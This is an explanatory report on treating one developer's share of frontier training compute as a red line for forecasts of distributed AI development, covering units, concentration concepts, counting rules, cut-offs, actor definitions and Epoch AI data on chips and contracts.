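# Compute concentration as a red line: when one developer's share of frontier training compute counts against distributed AI development

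## What is the compute concentration red line meant to test?

A compute concentration red line tests the forecast that several independent organisations will remain able to build the most advanced AI models. The forecaster decides in advance what share of the computing power behind those models one developer can hold before it must count as evidence against the forecast. Under one version of the rule, the forecaster lowers their confidence if a single actor holds more than 60% of documented frontier training compute for two consecutive quarters. "Documented" means that a public disclosure or a published outside estimate exists for the compute, and "frontier" limits the count to the largest training efforts of the day. The actor could be a laboratory, the parent company, the owner of the chips or a state, and the choice can change the result considerably.

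Nobody appears to have published a derivation of the two numbers. They are a proposal, and another threshold might work as well or better.

Crossing the red line also has no legal consequence for developers; it only requires the forecaster to revise a probability. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report, describes two compute thresholds that do have legal force or once did. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose systems "with systemic risk", and a US executive order, since rescinded, required companies to report on models above 10^26. Those thresholds apply to one model at a time, whoever trains it, whereas the concentration rule compares developers with each other.

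### Training compute and its units

A modern AI model is a network of numerical "weights". During training, an algorithm feeds examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Each example requires arithmetic across the network, so doubling both the network's size and the amount of training data roughly quadruples the arithmetic. Training compute is the total amount of this arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single multiplication or addition.

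The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Analysts measure computation in FLOP and the hardware that performs it in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines the unit by comparing a chip's theoretical peak rate of 8-bit operations with the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion per second. At that rate, one H100 performs about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP in a day, so a training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy 100,000 H100s for about 29 days. It would take longer in practice because chips do not sustain their peak rate.

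The number of chips a company has does not establish how much compute it has used for training. A company with a million H100e may not have trained anything large, because the same chips also run experiments and answer customers' queries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and development and serving users. Treating a share of chips as a share of training compute therefore requires an assumption about how developers use their chips.

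Compute matters because, for years, more of it has been associated with better models. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes the improvement from more compute, power and data as consistent, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says the gains were regular enough to be called "scaling laws". The Transformer article also describes later doubts, after companies reportedly saw weaker returns from ever larger initial training runs and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointed many observers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says more recent gains have come increasingly from post-training (further training after the initial run) and from extra computation while the model is in use.

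That weakens the link between the size of one training run and the quality of the model, which also weakens the case for watching training compute alone. Chips still matter, since post-training and use both need them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) calls computing power one of the most important inputs to training a new model, and notes that leaders of most major AI companies have publicly said they want more chips than they can get.

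### Concentrated in what sense?

Forecasters have long argued about whether "takeoff", the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, would be fast or slow. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* quotes the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who now prefers to ask how concentrated or distributed takeoff would be. Ngo's spectrum runs from takeoff within one organisation in one country to takeoff involving many organisations and countries. The red line covers only the part of this spectrum that concerns organisations. If takeoff happened in five rival laboratories in California, it would be distributed across organisations but concentrated in one country, and a rule about single developers would miss that geographic concentration.

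Barnett agrees that the spectrum matters but finds "concentrated" too loose a word, and splits it into three:

- Development: do a few companies or governments produce most of the state-of-the-art models?
- Service provision: do a few companies host the models and sell access to them?
- Control: do a few people decide what AI systems actually do, or do millions of users each direct their own?

AI development, services and control can be concentrated to different degrees. One developer could license its model to hundreds of hosts, or a few hosts could serve the whole world while letting their customers choose the tasks and fine-tune the models. Two people can therefore disagree about whether AI "is concentrated" and both be right, because they may be referring to different parts of it. In Barnett's reading, development is becoming concentrated, services show moderately strong signs of consolidating,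 and control looks more diffuse.

Barnett lists compute, along with revenue and research breakthroughs, as a possible measure of concentration in AI development. A company's share of training compute fits that category, but it gives little information about other kinds of concentration, such as in the market for AI services. If one company did 70% of the world's frontier training and then licensed the resulting models to fifty cloud providers, it would cross the red line even though the services market stayed open.

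A reader of Barnett's essay objected that everyone else depends on whoever dominates development or hosting, who could cut them off during takeoff. The reader expected that this would happen. Barnett answered with the example of Amazon, which owns its servers but gives customers wide discretion over what they run because it depends on the rental revenue. Contracts and law could protect users of AI in the same way. He also conceded that observers might wrongly believe that control is spread out.

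The Amazon comparison is reassuring only as long as renting out the machines is the best use of them. During takeoff, when a developer's models could do most of its research, the developer might earn more by keeping its chips to itself. So the objector may well be right that concentrated development leads to concentrated control. But that conclusion depends on premises about incentives and law that can't be established from compute figures, and the red line tests only whether development is concentrated.

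### Distributed development is not distributed training

Engineers also use "distributed" to describe a single training run spread over many machines or sites, which causes confusion here. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) classifies training runs by how many parties contribute compute and how many places the compute is located in.

| | Compute in one place | Compute in many places |
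|---|---|---|
| One party | Centralised training (xAI's Grok 3) | Distributed training (OpenAI's GPT-4.5) |
| Many parties | Hypothetical, no example | Decentralised training (INTELLECT-1) |

Companies spread a training run over several data centres mostly because of electricity. Kryś and colleagues put the largest runs of 2025 at well above 100 megawatts and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is hard to obtain at one site. Companies usually train several copies of the model at once, each on its own part of the data, and synchronise them periodically. Newer algorithms reduce the communication between sites, often by as much as a factor of 500, so the sites can be further apart and use slower connections.

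Training a model at many sites does not add a developer. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 at many sites, but all of that compute counts as OpenAI's for the red line. Distributed training may even concentrate development further. Kryś and colleagues expect it to help the leading companies get around power limits and so reinforce their dominance.

Decentralised training differs in that the compute comes from many contributors and, in the full version, no central body coordinates them. No training protocol had reached the full version when the paper appeared. If it worked at the frontier, it would make development more distributed, but it would also undermine the measurement of compute shares, since nobody could say whose compute it was. In 2025 it was far from the frontier. Start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million in total and had trained models of around 10 billion parameters, which did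 worse on benchmarks than others of similar size. Kryś and colleagues think improvement is likely but that the very large cloud companies will probably stay ahead, partly because they can adopt any useful technique themselves.

### Would one project be worse?

People disagree about whether crossing the red line would be bad, though the name suggests it would be. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would change if the western efforts to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) merged into a single project. This merger would also be the quickest conceivable way to cross the 60% threshold.

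The paper finds it unclear how a single project would affect racing. It would end the race between western companies, but regulation could temper that race too, and companies sometimes compete to be safer. Pooling chips might lengthen the American lead over China and allow more time for caution later, but China might respond by centralising its own effort, in which case the lead might not grow. The effect on security is also unclear, because a single project would have fewer systems to guard and better access to government help but would be a more tempting target.

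The effect on power is clearer. A single project would have no Western rival with the expertise to expose its misconduct or products that would push it to release its best systems, and it would work more closely with the government. Forethought worries that this raises the risk of a coup. Designers could build in checks and balances, but a sufficiently powerful project could drop those more easily than it could get rid of competitors. Forethought's best guess is that centralising is probably net bad, but it stresses how uncertain this is.

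Some critics of the paper argue that each additional project adds another chance of building a catastrophic AI, so fewer projects are better. Critics also point out that a group of projects is only as secure as its least secure member. Others object that the paper compares one project with several at the same date. They think it should compare them at the same level of capability, since most of the dangers depend on it. The most basic objection is that concentrated human power matters only if humans keep control of the AI, so the paper's conclusion depends on a low estimate of the chance that they lose it. Skeptics on the other side think a centralised project would be badly run or would slow progress.

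Whether people favor a single AI project depends largely on whether they are more afraid of AI systems seizing power or of people seizing it with AI's help. The red line cannot settle that disagreement and does not need to. But the disagreement makes a rule useful, because people who hope for a single project and people who dread one both have a reason to see what they expect in the same ambiguous figures.

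### Stating the forecast so that it can fail

"AI development will stay distributed" is too vague to test. Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, makes the parallel complaint about "slow takeoff", a phrase into which people easily smuggle other beliefs, for instance that the public will wake up in time or that the technical problems are easier. He prefers statements of the form "milestone X will happen at date Y". Distributed development, in that form, might read:

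*Until the end of 2030, at least three organisations, none of them under another's control, will each be able to train a model that matches the best of a year earlier, without needing a rival's weights or permission.*

The date, the three organisations and the one-year gap are illustrative, and a forecaster can choose others. Importantly, the statement does not mention compute shares, so a forecaster can check it by looking at models and who trained them. In November 2026, for example, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed tests of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, from the rivals Anthropic and OpenAI, and described two of the tested models as the leaders of its capabilities index. Such facts bear directly on the forecast and can be collected without counting chips.

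If the forecast were instead that no developer would exceed 60% of frontier training compute, a crossing would refute it by definition, and the forecaster would learn nothing about whether anyone else could still build a frontier model. When the forecast and the red line are separate, the line can be crossed while the forecast remains correct. For example, one company might hold 65% of the compute but spend much of it on failed experiments while two rivals keep pace with better algorithms. The forecast could also fail without a crossing if compute stayed evenly split but one laboratory found a much better training method and kept it secret.

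Crossing the red line is evidence against distributed AI development because compute helps developers make better models. If one developer has more than 60% of frontier training compute, the others share less than 40%, and some of them drop out of contention if the gap lasts. Each step of this argument can fail. Smaller developers can also catch up. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports, a developer with a third of the leader's compute would reach the leader's present level in about eight months. Crossing the line should therefore lower confidence in the forecast of distributed development, but it doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

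The threshold needs to be written down before the figures arrive because almost any figure can be explained away afterwards. Someone who believes in distributed development could see a share of 50% and say that the trouble starts at 60%, then see 65% and say that it starts at 80%. Someone who believes in concentration could treat every rise as vindication and dismiss every fall as noise. Setting the threshold beforehand prevents both. It also commits the forecaster to becoming slightly more confident in the forecast of distributed development when quarters pass without a crossing, provided that a crossing is more likely if the forecast is false and that enough data has been published to reveal one.

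## Which compute should be counted, and when?

A developer's share is a fraction, and the 60% rule leaves most of that fraction undefined. For an actor A and a quarter q:

share of A in q = (A's counted compute in q) ÷ (all actors' counted compute in q)

The forecaster has to choose a quantity to count (operations, chips or money), a minimum size for compute to qualify as frontier-scale, a way of assigning a run that lasted for months to particular quarters, and the actor whose compute is counted. Any of these choices can push a developer's share over 60% in a quarter when nobody has bought a chip or started a run.

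### Runs, research, chips or money

The narrowest measure is the FLOP used in final training runs, the ones that produce the versions companies release. An analyst can match each run's compute to a named model and check whether the run is frontier-scale. But this measure leaves out trial runs, failed runs and every model a company did not release.

Those omissions are large. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on serving users. The $5 billion is uncertain because the reports described part of it as $1 billion written off over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of the $5 billion. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic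 data (training text generated by other models) and other research.

Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before going public. Final training runs accounted for 12.3% of research and training spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends on the cost of one video model, which they could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the company's video models, the share is about 12%.

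A developer's share depends on whether the forecaster counts final runs or all research and training compute, unless every developer puts the same fraction into final runs. A company behind the frontier may put in a larger fraction, because it can copy what worked for the leaders and skip many of the experiments. Suppose a leader has 100 units of research and training compute and uses 10% of it in final runs, while a follower has 50 units and uses 20%. The leader then holds 67% of the research and training compute but only 50% of the final-run compute. MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai doesn't really, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question.

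A developer's final training runs can also shrink while its spending on compute grows, so counting only those runs can give the wrong trend. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Yet OpenAI's projected spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

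Epoch AI explains that most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a vast body of text, as in the post-training that follows. Around September 2024, researchers developed ways of training models to reason that made extra post-training unusually productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could now cut pre-training tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time than competition allowed. It instead post-trained a smaller model as far as it could. Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary, and GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5.

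Counting all research and training compute would avoid both problems, and it is probably the closest measure of a developer's ability to build its next model. But companies seldom publish it, and the figures they do publish are in dollars. Denain and Wu warn that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail and machines wait between them. If experiments got half as many operations per dollar as final runs, final runs with 10% of the spending would account for 18% of the FLOP. A minimum run size also makes little sense for a budget that covers thousands of small experiments, so the forecaster would have to apply the cut-off to developers instead, and count the whole research budget of any company that has trained a frontier-scale model.

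Capacity, in H100 equivalents (H100e), measures how much compute a developer could devote to training. Outsiders can estimate it from power figures, data centres and contracts. But the share not used to serve customers changes over time. According to Epoch AI's figures, research and training fell from about 74% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to roughly half in 2025. If two laboratories had equal capacity but one used 74% of it for research and training and the other used 50%, the first would have about 1.5 times as much compute for building models.

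Another limitation of the H100e unit is that it compares chips only by their peak 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that global capacity for agentic inference (running models on long, multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. A Russian news report on these estimates, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), adds that Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the agentic capacity by mid-2026 but only half of the peak compute. The inference figures come from a model of chip performance, and in one test real throughput was about half the modelled value. The gap still matters for training because much of post-training is now inference, in which the model generates attempts at tasks. A developer with newer chips may be able to do more of this than its H100e total suggests.

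A forecaster who measures capacity must also decide whose chips to count in the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI at 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 28% of the combined capacity of the five large developers that Epoch AI tracks. The world total includes chips used to rank advertisements and generate images, which have little bearing on who can build a frontier model. Using the world total would also make a 60% share almost unreachable.

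Compute spending covers every kind of chip and appears in company accounts, but some developers get more compute per dollar than others. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, or 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion, yet according to an OpenAI memo it had about three quarters of OpenAI's electrical capacity at the end of that year. If these two were the only developers, OpenAI's share would be 71% by spending and 58% by power, which fall on opposite sides of the line. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or rented cheaper or less power-efficient chips, or that the two figures may rest on different accounting.

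### FLOP from different kinds of training

A forecaster who counts only final training runs still has to add together different kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of post-training, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. A small amount of this training can change a model a great deal. An essay by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, and the score on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark rose from 50% to 95%. The extra training probably used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before it answered, but the essay argues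 that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have achieved almost nothing.

Simply adding pre-training and reinforcement learning compute together hides this. Suppose developer A trains a model with 100 units of pre-training, and developer B trains one with 60 units of pre-training and 6 of reinforcement learning. A's share is 100 out of 166, just over 60%, though B may well have the better model.

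Nobody knows how much weight to give reinforcement learning, though a higher weight seems the obvious fix. The return depends on the underlying model and the quality of the scoring, and researchers understand these interactions poorly. The balance between reasoning training and pre-training also shifts quickly, so a weight chosen in one year could be badly wrong in the next. At the time of the essay, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training was growing four- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI did not expect reasoning training to keep up that pace much beyond a year. Its estimates use the unweighted sum.

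That sum also omits some compute altogether. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one, and analysts usually count only the small model's training. Generating synthetic data can also take substantial compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took the equivalent of about a quarter of the pre-training budget. Developers also train separate reward models to score attempts during reinforcement learning. The omission is most awkward when the compute belongs to a competitor. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models to train on them. Anthropic's chips did that work as inference, so it appears in neither company's training total, even though MiniMax's progress may have depended on it.

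Other details of the count are easier to handle. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that the company's database includes a base model's pre-training in the total for each model built on it, so adding up the entries for a base model and three variants could count the same pre-training four times. Denain and Wu count it once, which is plainly right for calculating a share. Epoch AI also makes no adjustment for number format, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. On the chip that Denain and Wu use for their estimates, the peak rate is about 50% higher at 8 bits, so a developer that switches to 8-bit can raise its FLOP count without using more chip time.

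One could measure the quality of pre-trained models instead of the inputs used to train them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes this in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen, and lower is better. On OpenAI's main test set, its logarithm fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. As Mint's *Explained* reports, Pachocki concedes that laboratories use different test sets and that step-by-step reasoning adds a lot of capability without lowering perplexity. Perplexity also cannot replace a compute share, because developers' scores cannot be added into a total and divided into shares. But it could show whether a developer with most of the compute also has the better base models.

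### How large must a run be?

Suppose developer A has 50 units of training compute in a quarter, B has 20, C has 12, and five small developers have 18 between them. A's share is 50%. If the minimum run size is raised enough to exclude the five small developers, and all the compute of A, B and C still counts, A's share rises to about 61%.

| | Everyone counted | Higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 |
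| B | 20 | 20 |
| C | 12 | 12 |
| Five small developers | 18 | not counted |
| Total | 100 | 82 |
| A's share | 50% | 61% |

A's share has crossed 60%, though no developer's compute has changed. A stricter cut-off raises the leader's share whenever all of the leader's runs are large, but it can lower that share if some of them are small. If A's 50 units consisted of one run of 30 and many small ones, the higher cut-off would leave A with 30 of the 62 units counted, or 48%.

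The cut-off for which training runs count can be a fixed number of FLOP or a fraction of the largest run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will pass each kind of threshold up to 2028. Epoch AI uses a fixed cut-off of 10^23 FLOP for "large-scale" models and a moving one for "frontier" models, which must be among the ten largest by training compute at release.

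They began with all the compute that AI would use, for training and everything else, and assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower. They then allocated 40% of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after. To divide this among models of different sizes, they used a pattern in the 2017 to 2023 data: each tenfold step up in model size received about ten times as much of the year's training compute. Finally, they assumed that the largest run would take between 5% and 50% of the total, filled each size class with simulated models until its compute ran out, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times.

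| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new models each year, 2025–2028 | 14–16 | about 6–35 |

The number of new models above a fixed threshold grows every year. The medians imply about 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028. The number above the relative threshold stays at about 15 a year.

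Kumar and Manning report that their 90% intervals contain all the observed counts for 2020 to 2023. They fitted the model to data that includes those years, so this is a weaker test than predicting counts for years outside the data. Their database also covers only notable models, so it misses many small ones.

Their forecast can't be used as evidence that development will stay distributed either, because it partly assumes this. They treat the largest run's share of all training compute as a sign of concentration, because at 50%, no more than two developers could have trained at that scale. For 2025 to 2028 they favour lower shares because they expect more companies to reach the frontier. And 15 models could come from fewer than 15 developers, since one company can release several.

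A fixed cut-off has a serious defect for the red line because the leader's share falls as more small developers pass 10^25 FLOP and add to the total, even if none of them gets closer to the frontier. That threshold is already only a fiftieth of Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. A relative cut-off avoids this problem because it moves with the leaders' compute.

The choice of cut-off can substantially change a developer's measured share. In Kumar and Manning's data, runs smaller than a given fraction of the year's largest run account for roughly that same fraction of training compute. Excluding runs below a tenth of the largest therefore drops about 10% of the total, and excluding those below a fifth drops about 20%. A developer with half of all training compute, all of it in runs above the cut-off, would hold 56% of the remaining compute in the first case and 63% in the second.

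The forecast under test concerns organisations that can match the best model of a year earlier. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so that model took about a fifth as much compute as today's largest. If better methods have since halved the requirement, a developer can now match it with a tenth of the largest model's compute. A cut-off at a fifth would then exclude developers that still satisfy the forecast, so a tenth is safer.

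A relative cut-off has its own weakness. If A finished a run twelve times larger than any before it, every rival would fall below a tenth of the new maximum and A's share would jump to 100%. Kumar and Manning describe a version that bases the threshold on the largest model at the start of each three-month period, so a much larger new model cannot disqualify its rivals in the quarter when it appears, though it can in the next.

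### In which quarter does a run count?

Training takes months, and release can come months later. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. Transformer notes that OpenAI released the model the following February. Counting the compute at release would put all of it in the first quarter of 2025, months after the run probably ended. Spreading it evenly over May to September would put about 40% in the second quarter of 2024 and 60% in the third.

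Suppose the run uses 100 units of compute and is A's only run, while all other developers together use 50 units every quarter. Counting the whole run at release gives A a 67% share in that quarter and none in the others. Spreading it over the months of training gives A 44% in one quarter and 55% in the next, both below the red line. Counting at release makes shares jump when models are released, which is one source of false alarms.

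Spreading a run's compute over its training period is more accurate, but it requires start and end dates, which companies rarely give. A forecaster who guessed these dates for each run could shift compute from one quarter to another. Denain and Wu instead use a simple lag, matching a period's spending to the models released one quarter later. For GPT-4.5, that would be the last quarter of 2024, after the run had probably ended. One compromise is a fixed rule that assigns half of each run's compute to each of the two quarters before its release. This would place GPT-4.5's compute in the third and fourth quarters of 2024, a quarter late by Epoch AI's dates, but it would leave no room for discretion.

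Either way, a quarter's share stays provisional until the models trained in that quarter have been released. Outside estimates take longer. Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of their fit because the database lags releases by a few months. Under the half-and-half method, the last relevant releases can come as late as six months after the quarter ends, and allowing another three months for estimates seems reasonable.

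### A full version of the rule

The version below counts final training runs, even though this leaves out much other compute, because only final runs can be tied to particular models and required to meet a minimum size.

- Quantity: the FLOP of the final training run of each released model, with pre-training and post-training added without weights. A base model's training counts once, however many variants follow.
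- Actor: the laboratory that directed the run, whoever owns the laboratory or the chips.
- Documentation: the developer's own figure or, failing that, the central value of a published outside estimate. Runs with neither stay out of the count.
- Cut-off: a run counts if it used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest documented run among models released before the quarter began.
- Booking: half of the run's FLOP goes to each of the two quarters before the quarter of release.
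- Reading: the forecaster calculates the shares nine months after the quarter ends and does not revise them.
- Crossing: the same laboratory has more than 60% in two consecutive quarters.

A model released in August 2027, for example, would count half towards January to March of that year and half towards April to June. It could not raise the cut-off for either quarter, however large it was, because it came out after both had begun. The forecaster would calculate the two shares at the end of December 2027 and the end of March 2028. If one laboratory exceeded 60% in both quarters, the crossing would date from the first half of 2027.

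## Who counts as a single actor?

The rule set out above assigns each training run to the laboratory that directed it. A forecaster could instead credit the compute to the laboratory's parent company, the owner of the chips, the company that designed them or the country where the chips are located. One actor is already above 60% when compute is counted by chip designer or by country, while every actor is well below 60% under the other three methods.

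| Unit | Largest actor | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | OpenAI | Capacity of five large US laboratories, end of 2025 | 28% |
| Parent company | Google | The same five, with Google's and Meta's whole running fleets | about 39% |
| Chip owner | Google | World AI compute, end of 2025 | about 25% |
| Chip designer | Nvidia | World AI compute | over 60% |
| Country | United States | AI compute added since 2022 | 72% |

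All of these figures count chips rather than the final training runs that the rule counts. They illustrate how a share changes depending on who is treated as a single actor, but they cannot establish that any actor has crossed the red line.

### The laboratory and its parent company

For this purpose, a laboratory is the organisation that decides which models to train. OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies that rent nearly all their chips. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are divisions of much larger companies, and xAI became SpaceXAI after SpaceX bought it. Epoch AI (2026) began its estimates with these five partly because it knows the American industry better. Adding the leading Chinese laboratories would lower each one's share of compute somewhat.

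Whether to count the laboratory or its parent company matters most for Google. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 3.4 million were running. Google's finance chief has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI's central guess is that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half, through business customers who use its Gemini models, and 57% of the other half. That comes to 46% of the running fleet, or about 1.6 million H100e, though the true share could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. Google uses the rest to rank advertisements, support search and other products, and serve outside customers, including Anthropic.

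DeepMind has 26% of the five laboratories' computing capacity. If we count all the chips Google and Meta are running, instead of only those their laboratories use, Google's share rises to about 39% and OpenAI's falls from 28% to 20%. This counts some chips twice, because Anthropic rents part of Google's fleet.

One argument for counting the whole company is that Google's management could move chips from advertising to DeepMind if it decided that better models were worth the lost revenue. But those chips already have other uses. Google has promised many of them to cloud customers, and Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, which includes the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Counting the whole company rather than just its AI lab also makes almost no difference when the forecaster counts final training runs, because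 chips that rank advertisements add nothing to those runs.

### Owners, designers and countries

When compute is counted by owner, a rented chip is credited to the cloud company that rents it out. By this count, Google held roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of that capacity came from TPUs, chips that Google designs itself. The five American "hyperscalers", the companies that build data centres on the largest scale, are Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that together they owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

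The five companies that together hold 71% are not a single actor, because they compete for chips and customers and nobody directs them jointly. Their combined share therefore doesn't show that the red line has been crossed. The largest owner has about 25%.

These shares may already be out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an estimate that the chip company Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling about 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, twice the previous quarter's total. Google's entire stock of TPUs at the end of 2025 was less than 4 million H100e. Google's share may well have risen since then, but some of the new TPUs may belong to Anthropic, which also planned to buy a large number in 2026.

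Ownership is also hard to establish. Epoch AI attributes it informally, and may credit a data centre to one technology company when outside investors own part of it. In some financing deals, the legal owner is almost irrelevant. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes deals in which a company created for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while Broadcom backs the debt. The first deal raised $35 billion. A strict count by owner would credit a frontier training run on those chips to the company that bought them, which has no researchers, rather than to Anthropic.

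If chip designers count as actors, the red line has already been crossed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts Nvidia at over 60% of the world's AI compute. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia had sold more than 13 million of the world's total of about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Counting by manufacturer would show even greater concentration, since TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip. Both facts matter to anyone worried about supply, but Nvidia's share could be the same whether two laboratories or twenty were training frontier models on its chips.

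The United States' share of AI compute has also passed 60%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Understanding AI (2026), citing Epoch AI, puts the American share at more than 70% and growing.

Epoch AI's pages give several different figures for China, largely because they measure different things:

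- Chinese companies owned just over 5% of world AI compute at the end of 2025. This goes by where the owner has its headquarters and leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.
- About 10% of the compute added since 2022 ended up in China. This goes by physical location and includes chips that China makes itself.
- China had 15% of the performance of the world's GPU clusters in May 2025, when the United States had about three-quarters. Epoch AI took this from a database of individual clusters, so the fall from 15% to 10% need not mean that China lost ground.

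Smuggling probably explains much of the gap between 5% and 10%. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median to what Chinese companies officially own would bring their share to roughly 8%. The rest of the gap may come from the two estimates' different periods and methods.

The two American figures, 71% and 72%, are close only by coincidence. The 71% covers five companies' chips worldwide, while the 72% covers all chips located in the United States, regardless of who owns them.

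An American share above 60% is no evidence against the forecast under test, which concerns organisations and not countries.

### A crossing without a new chip

Capacity can also move from one laboratory to another by contract. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, near Memphis, and part of the larger Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI put Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100e. Moving that amount from one laboratory to the other, in Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, gives:

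| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.19 million H100e (19%) | 1.49 million H100e (24%) |
| xAI | 0.62 million H100e (10%) | 0.32 million H100e (5%) |
| All five laboratories | 6.13 million H100e | 6.13 million H100e |

Epoch AI's later documentation gives Colossus 1 a slightly lower capacity of 276,000 to 280,000 H100e. At that capacity, Anthropic still reaches 24%, and xAI keeps between 5% and 6%.

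The contract raises Anthropic's share by about five percentage points, although no new chips have been built. A laboratory that already had 56% of capacity would have crossed the red line by signing the same contract. If capacity were counted by owner, no shares would have changed, because SpaceX still owns the chips.

The table applies a 2026 contract to 2025 estimates, so it does not show either company's current position. SpaceX kept building, and Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's own laboratory still had about 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026, after giving up Colossus 1. SpaceX's other tenants include Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, which agreed to rent 110,000 chips from October 2026 for $920 million a month.

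A forecaster who measures capacity should count chips toward the tenant's share for as long as the tenant decides what they run. SpaceX cannot train its own models on machines that are busy with Anthropic's work. The rule instead counts final runs, so the contract has no effect on the count until Anthropic releases a model trained at Colossus 1. If Anthropic only uses Colossus 1 to serve customers, its measured share may never change, although the deal could free other chips for training.

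### Investors, suppliers and rivals

A developer and its compute supplier are easy to classify when renting compute is their only connection. Anthropic's case is harder because its largest suppliers also invest in it, sell its models and compete with it. According to the Hindustan Times report on Anthropic's prospectus, Amazon has invested about $18 billion and may add up to $15 billion more, while Google has invested about $23 billion and committed another $20 billion tied to performance targets. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and $114.5 billion with Google over the coming decade, whether or not it uses the capacity. Cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and all three companies also build or sell competing models.

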